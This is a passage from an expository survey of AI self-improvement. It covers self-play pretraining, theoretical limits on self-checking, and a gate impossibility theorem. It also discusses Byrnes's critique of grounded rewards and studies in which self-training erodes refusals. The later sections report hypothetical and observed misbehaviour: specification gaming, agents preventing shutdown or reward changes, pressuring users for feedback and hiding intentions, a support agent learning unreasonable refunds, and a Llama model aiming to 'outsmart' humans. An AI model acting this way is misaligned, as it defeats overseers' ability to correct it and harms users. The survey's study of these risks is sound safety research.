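The clearest way to separate the effects of self-play from those of pretraining is to start from random weights, as *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) does with two small networks. One network, the generator, writes computer programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict their output. Neither trains on any human text, image or recording.

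The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its language, a variant of Brainfuck, has eight basic instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, changing their values, looping, and reading or writing bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). Every sequence of instructions runs, so even a random network writes working programs. Each round has four steps:

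1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds old programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
2. The machine runs each program, which prints a sequence of bytes.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from those before it.
4. The generator trains to write more programs that earn a high reward.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict. But this would bring back the noisy television problem, because a program could earn a high reward just by printing random bytes.

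They chose a reward that compares two directions. One is the gradient, which describes how the learner's weights would have to change to predict this output better. The other is the way the weights have actually moved since the halfway point of training so far. In round $e$, the reward for a program with output $y_i$ is

$$r_i = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|.$$

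Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the learner's prediction error, $\theta_e$ is its current weights, and $P_e$ rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. Suppose a learner has only two weights, and training recently moved the first by 2 and the second by 0. If we ignore $P_e$ and the signs, three programs might score as follows.

| Program's output | Gradient | Reward |
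|---|---|---|
| A pattern already mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random bytes | (0, 3) | 0 |
| A new pattern that extends a familiar one | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 |

Random bytes earn no gradient reward because they don't keep moving the weights in the same direction, as recurring patterns do.

### How well it transferred

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on real data without further training. Its error fell predictably as they used more computation $C$, following the curve

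$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b},$$

where $E$ is the level the error approaches. With $b = 0.123$, the value for text, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to $E$. The table compares the exponents with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data.

| Data | Self-play exponent | Exponent from training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
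| Small photographs | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |
| C program code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

Self-play can have a similar exponent and still be less accurate, because its curve approaches a higher level $E$. One of the smaller learners, with a million parameters, needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of web text. Blind guessing needs 8 bits, and large models trained on text need about 1 or less.

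The high exponent for DNA also needs careful interpretation. The data uses eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case. Predicting only these symbols reduces the loss to 3 bits per symbol, and keeping track of the case could bring it close to 2. The same learner reached 2.29, so it may not have learned anything specific to biology.

Even so, the generator was useful, since progress was much slower with programs drawn from a fixed random distribution over the same language. By round 512 the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers, powers, and quadratic and cubic sequences, while none of 164 million random programs printed any of these. New learners also did better on programs from later in the generator's training.

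A second comparison used sequences from randomly generated grammars, with a nested structure like that of language. These sequences worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. Only the self-play learner could pick up all six test tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input.

The learner was also a good starting point for ordinary training. A 24-million-parameter model that started from it needed 35% less data to finish training on sound recordings, and 28% less on photographs, than one that started from random weights. Its lead in accuracy had mostly disappeared by the end of training, and these figures don't include the computation used for self-play.

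### What people chose

Cowsik and colleagues picked the reward after trying several on a small scale. The table gives the error in bits per byte for some of the alternatives.

| Version | Text | Photographs | Speech | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Same reward without the absolute value | 5.06 | 6.14 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Measured fall in the learner's error | 7.40 | 7.59 | 3.67 | 3.57 |
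| Chosen reward, shuffled between programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 | 2.50 |
| Random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 | 3.02 |

The measured fall in error, a direct form of learning progress, did badly, partly because some runs became unstable. More surprisingly, the shuffled version, which gives each program another program's reward, kept about three quarters of the gain on text over random programs. Much of that gain must therefore come from something other than rewarding the right programs, perhaps from reusing and altering old ones.

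The researchers also used real data to choose settings such as the learning rates and batch size, because the synthetic programs gave no obvious way to choose them. They picked the settings with the lowest average error on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this leaks a little information from real data, although neither network trained on it. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language, based on patterns that human programmers often use. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results don't show whether the method works at the size of a useful language model.

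### Mathematics from axioms

Cowsik and colleagues note that an earlier system, Minimo, also started from random weights. Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described it in *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). People give Minimo the axioms of a subject in a formal language, and one network learns both to propose theorems and to prove them.

Minimo starts with a random network, which would normally write nonsense, so a program allows only symbols that keep each conjecture well formed. The same network then guides a search for a proof, and a proof checker determines which steps are valid. Training steers the network towards conjectures that are hard for it but that it can still prove. A failed search still proves other statements along the way, so Minimo also trains on those as if they had been its goals.

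In propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, Minimo's conjectures became harder and it got better at finding proofs. It trained without human theorems or proofs, but people supplied the axioms, the formal language and the checker. Like the Conjecturer in the later Lean experiments, Minimo can be rewarded for hard theorems that aren't worth knowing.

### Adding a few human examples

R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, adds human examples to R-Zero's loop of a Challenger and a Solver. The examples are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct, a collection from the web. The Challenger sees zero to five of them before writing a question. The Solver trains on the human and generated questions that it answers correctly 30 to 70% of the time.

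| Training | Qwen3-4B, average of nine benchmarks | Qwen3-8B, average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, the whole collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Self-play with 5% of the human questions slightly beat training on all of them with the larger model, but scored 3.6 points lower with the smaller one. SPICE, which uses documents but no human questions, beat self-play with 1% of the human questions on both models.

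The human examples probably don't account for all of R-Few's lead over R-Zero. R-Few also selects questions in a new way and briefly trains the Challenger to use the right format. With the 8B model, R-Few led R-Zero by 3.4 points in mathematics, and removing only the new selection method lowered its score by 1.9 points. The ablations did not include a version that kept these changes but dropped the human examples.

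Examples seemed to keep the questions from drifting. R-Zero's score for variety of wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then later rose, mainly because the questions had become extremely long. With examples, R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety. The choice of examples also affected what the model learned. Questions from one subject mostly helped with that subject, though mathematics questions helped more widely.

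### Conventions that self-play can't discover

Some human knowledge is arbitrary, so practice alone can't reveal it. Suppose one agent sees one of ten objects and sends a single word, and another agent must pick the object. Both get a reward if the choice is right. With ten words, there are 3,628,800 ways to give each object its own word. All of them earn full reward, but only one matches English. If human examples fix the meanings of eight words, only two of these ways remain.

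Ryan Lowe and colleagues studied how to combine supervised training with self-play in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (2020). They tested the combination, which they called supervised self-play, in games like this one, including one with photographs and English descriptions. Agents that first imitated human language and then practised together did better than agents that did the reverse. Agents that start with self-play invent a private code, which they then have to unlearn.

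Human conventions matter less in games such as Go, because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees its expected result whatever conventions the opponent follows. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, as the Overcooked experiment showed. Human examples can also help in competitive games, as replays did for AlphaStar, mainly by supplying strategies that would take too long to find by chance.

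Cowsik and colleagues make a similar distinction for prediction. Some structure, such as repetition and nesting, appears in many kinds of data, and a model can learn it from programs. Other information depends on the particular world that produced the data, such as what a word means or where a river runs. They argue that a model can get this second kind only from contact with that world, so more self-play can't replace that contact.

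## What theory says about improvement without an outside check

If some knowledge comes only from contact with the world, a language model that sets, answers and marks its own problems might seem unable to improve at all. Critics of self-generated training argue for this view using the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

### The argument from information

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $Y$ tells someone about $X$. Suppose that data $D$ depend on some truth $X$, and that a procedure produces $Z$ from $D$ with no further access to $X$. Then

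$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

If a question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand, a textbook that prints the right one 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. If a student copies the textbook and makes a random mistake 10% of the time, the copy is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. The student cannot recover the lost information by working from the copy alone.

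Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to a model that trains on its own output. Let $Z_t$ be the model after round $t$ and $D_t$ the text it writes. The next model learns only from $D_t$, so

$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1} \quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

They conclude that the model's knowledge of the task can never grow, and they predict collapse. In their unfinished work, a judge model developed its own marking criteria and trained repeatedly on its earlier verdicts. It grew stricter each time until it rejected nearly every answer, although the answers had not changed.

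The theorem alone doesn't predict collapse, because it allows the information to stay the same. The decline has to come from losses during copying. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, separate the two effects. If a successor $R$ learns to imitate samples from a model $Q$, its expected loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R).$$

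The first term is fixed. The second measures how much $R$ differs from $Q$ and is zero when they are identical, so perfect imitation changes nothing. But with a finite sample, rare outputs drop out by chance. In the simplest case, each generation copies the frequencies in $N$ samples from the last one, and expected diversity is multiplied by $1-1/N$ each time. With 100 samples, half the expected diversity is gone after 69 generations. Neural networks don't copy frequencies this literally, so the formula shows how diversity can be lost but can't predict how quickly.

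A model can become more accurate without gaining information. Majority voting, which R-Zero uses to mark answers, pushes a model towards its most common answer. If a model answers a two-option question correctly in 60% of attempts, voting can raise its accuracy to nearly 100%. This adds no information, because the model already favoured the right answer. R-Zero can therefore improve for several rounds without contradicting the theorem. Wang and colleagues tracked R-Zero for 15 rounds and describe the model in the later rounds as fitting text it could already generate.

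### Computation can make information usable

Mutual information does not measure how much computation it takes to use the information in data. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so by this measure someone who knows the rules has nothing left to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that AlphaZero learned from only the rules and a training algorithm, both of which are simple to describe.

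Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is using the data. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods available to an observer. The usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where the first term is the lowest average prediction error those methods can reach without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest they can reach with it. An encrypted letter and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with the letter's topic. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it creates usable information.

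Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Factoring 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography relies on the assumption that some calculations are easy to do but impractical to reverse. If a model solves an easily checked problem once in 200 attempts, it can identify the correct attempt by checking them all, then train on it. If its successes share a pattern, the model may learn to solve similar problems on the first attempt.

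Go is harder to check in this way, because proving that a move is best can take as much work as finding it. But a program can easily check who won a finished game, and AlphaZero trained on that result together with its own search.

Zenil and colleagues accept that computation can uncover information already in the data, and add that this never violates the data-processing inequality. If a prize is hidden at random in one of eight boxes, its location carries three bits of information. Opening four boxes reveals two bits on average, and opening more raises that average, but never above three. The inequality sets this limit but doesn't provide a way to compare learners below it.

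### No human data and no test of correctness

Zenil and colleagues distinguish a training loop without human-written data from one without an independent signal of correctness. The phrase "no outside data" blurs the two, but critics worry about loops that lack the independent signal, and the loops that have worked have one. For example, a chess or Go program can generate all its own games without human data, but the rules and win condition still test it independently because they stay fixed as the program changes, so a lost game counts as a loss however confident the program becomes.

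Experiments described earlier cover all four combinations except the ordinary one, in which people supply both the problems and the answers.

| Training | Human-written problems or games | Independent test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | Rules of the game | Overtook the strongest earlier programs |
| Absolute Zero | None, apart from one trivial program | Python | Better coding and mathematics |
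| Majority voting, as tested by Shafayat and colleagues | Problems, with the answers hidden | None | Rose, then collapsed |
| R-Zero | None | None | Rose, then declined |

These systems differ in many other ways, but in the third row, human-written problems did not prevent collapse when nothing outside the model graded the answers.

A little outside correction can be enough to keep a self-training loop accurate. Zenil and colleagues model a loop in which each generation mixes some outside data into what it copies from the last. If the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If it falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the error remains forever. The remaining error depends on the total correction over time, so the outside share can shrink towards zero and still correct the loop, as long as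 it shrinks slowly enough.

Li and colleagues express the benefit of an outside signal $S$ as an extra term:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t).$$

The last term is the information $S$ provides about the task that the model doesn't already contain. This describes a laboratory measurement well but a proof checker poorly. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic already contains, in Shannon's sense, every answer a multiplication program could give, so the term would be zero even though the program helps. To explain why exact checkers work, the formula needs to measure usable information instead of mutual information.

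Li and colleagues also count a frozen judge as an outside signal, because it can't drift with the model. If that judge is a copy of the starting model, it adds no new information about the world. But it can still keep training stable, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues, and restore something a later version has forgotten.

### The Self-Improvement Problem

Suppose a system proposes changes to itself and an automatic test decides which to adopt. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether any such test, which they call a gate, can be fully reliable. They treat the current system and a proposed replacement as programs $p$ and $q$, each with a score $J$ for its true quality. A gate $V(p,q)$ always finishes and outputs 1 to accept the replacement or 0 to reject it. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

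They proved that no gate is both, even with a very simple score that gives a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. The proof builds a candidate that defeats any given gate:

1. Start with a program $p$ that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate $q$ that contains the gate's code and runs it to find out whether the gate would accept $q$.
3. If the gate accepts, $q$ outputs 0. If the gate rejects, $q$ outputs 1.

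If the gate accepts $q$, it has adopted a program no better than $p$, and if it rejects $q$, it has turned down a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues also wrote the main proofs in Lean. They acknowledge that the technique is old and that their theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide such questions about what other programs do.

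The result assumes that programs may run for any length of time, that the score depends on everything they eventually do, and that one gate must give the right answer for every possible pair. It also assumes that the candidate can run or predict the gate. The task becomes trivial if the gate needs only one of the two guarantees, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Other changes help less than they might seem to.

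| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Let the gate use random numbers and be wrong up to a third of the time | Still impossible, because a program could try every random sequence and take the likelier verdict |
| Keep the gate's code secret | The defeating candidate still exists but is harder to find |
| Ask only for one improvement from a stream of proposals | Still impossible, even if the searcher can read the code that writes the proposals |
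| Demand a proof with every change | Sound, but misses infinitely many real improvements |
| Let the gate consult a person | The theorem doesn't apply |

The theorem covers only computable procedures. It doesn't show whether a person would judge $q$ any better, so the last row is not a reason to trust people's verdicts.

Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore a guarantee. If the gate runs each program for at most $T$ steps and considers at most $B$ proposals, each of which must arrive within a time limit, it can test them all and will find an improvement whenever the list contains one. The defeating candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search, which takes longer than $T$ steps.

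This guarantee covers only what programs do within $T$ steps. Moser and colleagues give a sequence of updates in which the tested score rises every time while the true score falls. The sequence for six tasks is as follows.

| Version | Solves in time | Solves, but too slowly | Fails | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
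| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and sacrifices another. The gate measures its score correctly, and the loss doesn't come from programs gaming it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose this particular loss.

### Does checking stay ahead of solving?

Other theorists have tried to predict how far a model can improve by checking its own work. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, suppose that a model improves because it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. In their experiments, a model writes several answers to each problem, scores them and discards those with poor scores. It then trains on the remaining answer in which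 it has the most confidence, adjusted for the answer's length.

Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about a single answer and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the selected one. Lower values are supposed to mean greater ability. The theory assumes that both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s-U_v)-b.$$

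If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, solving catches up with checking and progress slows exponentially. Suppose $U_s$ starts at 10 and $U_v$ at 6, with $\alpha$ twice $\beta$ and $b=0$. Both level off at 2. If $U_v$ starts at 7 instead, the initial gap is smaller and both level off at 4.

Over ten passes through the training problems, the uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, closely followed exponential curves. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues also replaced some selected answers with ones from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this added 1.2 points to Phi-4-mini's accuracy and 3.4 to that of a small Llama model. On GSM8K, it barely changed Phi-4-mini's accuracy and lowered the Llama model's by 0.8 points. Whether the outside answers came early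 or late made little difference.

Much of this theory is assumed, because Sun and colleagues chose the equations by analogy with physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn. An exponential curve fitted to ten measurements would match many processes that slow down and level off. More seriously, the theory measures ability by the model's own certainty. The voting experiments ended with models that gave the same wrong answer to almost everything, and such a model would score very high on this measure. The fitted limit therefore predicts when a model will stop becoming more certain, which may not be when it stops becoming more accurate.

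The assumption that a model can check answers better than it solves problems can also fail. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports the gap between checking and solving on GSM8K for several versions of the language model Qwen-1.5. With one method of checking, the gap was +7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version, −6.1% for the 14-billion and +4.6% for the 72-billion. With a different method, the gap for the 14-billion version was +1.8%. Whether a model can check better than it solves seems to depend on how it is asked to check, and the gap doesn't always grow with model size.

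### How much noise a check can have

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, asks instead when a single training update should help on average, given that both the attempts and the marking contain errors. Let $g^*$ be the ideal direction in which to change the model's weights. The actual update is

$$\hat g = \rho\, g^* + \xi_G + \xi_V + b,$$

where $\rho$ says how well the model's own scoring agrees with true quality, $\xi_G$ is random noise from the attempts, $\xi_V$ is random noise from the marking, and $b$ is a consistent error. If $b$ is negligible and the two kinds of noise are independent, the update helps on average whenever

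$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}_V}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the update and $L$ is an upper limit on how sharply the score function can curve. Each SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio, so its inverse grows with the noise. The table uses invented values with $\rho = 0.8$.

| Noise in attempts ($1/\text{SNR}_G$) | Noise in marking ($1/\text{SNR}_V$) | $\eta L$ | Right-hand side | Improvement guaranteed? |
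|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.03 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | Yes |

The first row resembles a model that marks its own work, and the second resembles a system like AlphaZero, where the rules of the game determine the winner without error. Chojecki calls the obstacle in the first row the "Hallucination Barrier" and advises developers to strengthen the verifier. Smaller updates can also overcome it. In the third row, the marking is as noisy as in the first, but each update is half as large, and that is enough to satisfy the inequality. Some update size satisfies it whenever $\rho$ is positive, as Chojecki also derives, so random noise slows learning but doesn't make improvement impossible.

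The assumptions about $\rho$ and $b$ matter far more. If the marking is consistently wrong in the same way, the average update may point away from the ideal direction, in which case no update size will help. Wilson and colleagues came close to measuring this with their corrupted labels. The average update still pointed the right way when the errors were random, but it pointed slightly the wrong way when enough errors were correlated with answer length.

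A model that marks its own work is likely to make consistent errors, because gaps in its knowledge affect both its answers and its verdicts. The paper's self-marking case nevertheless assumes that $\rho$ is close to 1. A related theorem shows that averaging $M$ judges divides the noise in the marking by $M$, but only if their errors are independent, which the errors of copies of one model can't be. The inequality is a sufficient condition for improvement, so a system that violates it may still improve. Chojecki suggests, as a heuristic without proof, that $\rho$ falls as training optimizes harder for an imperfect score.

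### What follows for systems in use

Few working systems are closed loops of the kind the information argument describes. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator. Based on their reading of the literature rather than on measurements, they rank evaluators from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and judge that stronger evaluators go with stronger improvement. The term "self-improvement" can also mislead, since Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define it so that it may include separate verifiers and teacher models.

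Zenil and colleagues claim in the title of their paper that self-improvement and a technological singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. Their mathematics supports a narrower claim, that imitating one's own output gives no direction for improvement. They also say that leading developers already combine language models with symbolic methods, so their argument is little help in judging how near self-improvement or a singularity is.

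The theorem about gates concerns the decision to replace a whole system, whereas Absolute Zero and similar methods check answers to individual problems and then train on the results. AlphaGo Zero did have a bounded gate, a match that each new network had to win against the current best. The theorem does not show that such a test must fail. But the match tests a network only in those games against that opponent, so a network could pass and still be vulnerable to an attack like the one that beat KataGo.

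None of these results rules out long-run improvement for a system that checks its work with Python, Lean or the rules of a game, or shows where that improvement will stop. The practical concern is with systems that rely on a model's own verdicts. More attempts and more judges can remove random errors in those systems, but correcting a mistake that all the judges share requires outside evidence.

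## Who sets the goals when the tasks are self-generated

An outside check can be exact and still reward the wrong thing, as when Lean accepted proofs of theorems that weren't worth proving. "Less supervision" can therefore mean that a system needs fewer tasks and answers from people, or that it needs less guidance about what it is for. Nearly all the methods described so far reduce only the need for tasks and answers.

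Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot in simulated rooms and gives it one point for each gram of dust it picks up. A teacher program chooses rooms by regret, the gap between the robot's score and the best achievable score. In a room with 50 grams of dust, the robot learns to collect all of it and scores 50. The best achievable score in the time allowed is 200, which the robot could reach by repeatedly emptying its bin onto the floor and collecting the dust again. Its regret is therefore 150, and the teacher keeps choosing this room until the robot learns to tip out the dust.

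This curriculum has made the robot four times better at its goal but has not improved the goal itself. Someone still has to notice that the goal is bad and change the reward, as people had to do when the hide-and-seek agents exploited faults in their simulator.

### Rewards measured in the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think agents could need much less human guidance of both kinds. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will learn mostly from their own interaction with the world. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

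Outside mathematics, many rewards come from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert might rate a cake recipe highly without baking the cake. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. Other possible signals include exam results, heart rate, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

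A single signal would be a poor goal for a general assistant, so they suggest a reward that adapts to the user. A simple version would combine signals $s_1$ to $s_n$ using adjustable weights:

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n.$$

If a user asks to get fitter, the system might start with a reward that gives daily steps a weight of 0.8 and sleep a weight of 0.2. The agent learns to raise this reward. If the user then reports feeling exhausted, a second learning process, which aims to improve the user's feedback, shifts weight from steps to sleep. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. It could allow a small amount of human feedback to direct a large amount of independent practice.

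They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that reason in unfamiliar ways could be harder to understand. But they expect some safety benefits. People could correct a bad reward step by step, and real experiments take time, which might slow self-improvement. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment between what the agent pursues and what people want.

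### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for reinforcement learning agents, agrees that future systems will probably learn from experience. But in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), he argues that the proposal gives no reward that would remain safe if a very capable agent maximised it.

Part of the problem is specification gaming, in which an agent earns the reward in a way its designers didn't want. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

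Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem that arises because agents of this kind plan using a learned forecast of reward, which can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes compares this with a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to judge addiction as bad, even though the drug would stimulate their brain's reward system. Similarly, an agent acting on its learned goals could prevent its programmers from changing its reward.

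User feedback is supposed to correct such mistakes, but an agent can also raise its score by pressuring the user to give positive feedback. Byrnes adds that adjusting the weights on the signals doesn't help if every combination becomes dangerous when a capable agent maximises it.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver gave a partial answer. He said a system that responded to people's distress would change course when its behaviour began to upset them, but that making this safe would need an enormous amount of research. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway, because it hinders building very capable systems. Byrnes replied that ordinary debugging, in which developers run the agent, notice bad behaviour and change the reward, should keep working for now. He expects it to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and hide its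 intentions.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people could still correct an agent capable enough to resist. Silver and Sutton don't explain what would stop such an agent from interfering with its feedback, so Byrnes has identified a real gap. Byrnes's stronger claim, that every combination of signals would be dangerous, rests on examples and assumes an agent that can overpower its users.

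### Two companies betting on experience

Silver and Sutton have since joined separate companies to pursue these ideas. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Its recruits include Wojciech Czarnecki, who led the work on spinning tops, and three other former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. Kahn notes that in reinforcement learning, the person training the model sets the reward.

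Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the lab wants to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton described current deep learning methods as "weak and inefficient".

Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. This criticism applies to much self-generated training, in which a model or simulator produces the tasks, but less to chess, where the simulator contains the whole game. Even learning from the real world would leave open which outcomes an agent should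 pursue.

### What happens to earlier safety training

People often train a language model to refuse dangerous requests before it starts training on tasks it generates itself. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure whether the model still refuses those requests, so further training could weaken the refusals without lowering the reward.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested this on three small models that already refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero's method and, separately, with EVOL-RL, which uses mathematics problems without answer labels. They measured refusals on 520 harmful requests.

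Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, also studied other forms of self-improvement. One coding agent, SE-Agent, kept its model's weights fixed but stored strategies from its earlier work. Another system, AFlow, rearranged the steps an agent used to produce an answer. Shao and colleagues measured how often agents refused requests for harmful code.

| Model or agent | What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
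|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Weights, through EVOL-RL | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | Weights, through EVOL-RL | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Weights, through EVOL-RL | 96.2% | 72.1% |
| SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Order of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Training with Absolute Zero's method produced a similar fall in refusals in the three small models. Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps, after which the refusal rate levelled off at about 70 to 75%. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to lower it further, although the levelling off gives some reason to doubt this.

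Liu and colleagues compared self-training with and without safeguards, so these results don't show that self-generated tasks are worse for safety than tasks written by people. They also cite earlier evidence that ordinary training on harmless examples can weaken refusals, so the cause may be any further training that ignores safety. But self-generated training makes the problem harder to control, because developers don't choose each example and the loop can run for a long time without anyone checking it.

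Shao and colleagues also found that all the published Absolute Zero models gave fewer safe answers than the models they had started from. When the researchers repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. Since the published models had started from base models, this decline is weaker evidence that self-training undoes deliberate safety training. The experiment on instruction-tuned models is a more direct test of that.

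The damage was difficult to repair. A short round of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. SE-Agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9% when the researchers told it to treat its stored strategies as references rather than rules.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed because it had learned that refunds bring good ratings. The rating was the kind of grounded user feedback that Silver and Sutton recommend, and it measured the customer's satisfaction accurately but left out the interests of the business.

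*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes two ways such changes can take hold after release. One agent may repeatedly earn high rewards by breaking its constraints, or a group of agents may copy a member that does. In its tests, initially aligned models drifted towards unaligned behaviour, and alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave limited protection.

### A worrying remark from a Llama model

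Zhao and colleagues noticed a different warning sign in the reasoning of the Llama model they trained with Absolute Zero. In one passage, the model's stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment".

The model made the remark while planning a deliberately confusing program, and Absolute Zero rewards its proposer for tasks that the solver finds hard. The remark may therefore have been an exaggerated description of what the model was rewarded for. Zhao and colleagues reported several worrying passages but not how often they occurred or whether the untrained model produced similar ones, so the passages are much weaker evidence than the measured fall in refusals. They do show that a reward for correct answers barely constrains what the model writes before answering.

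### Holding part of the model still

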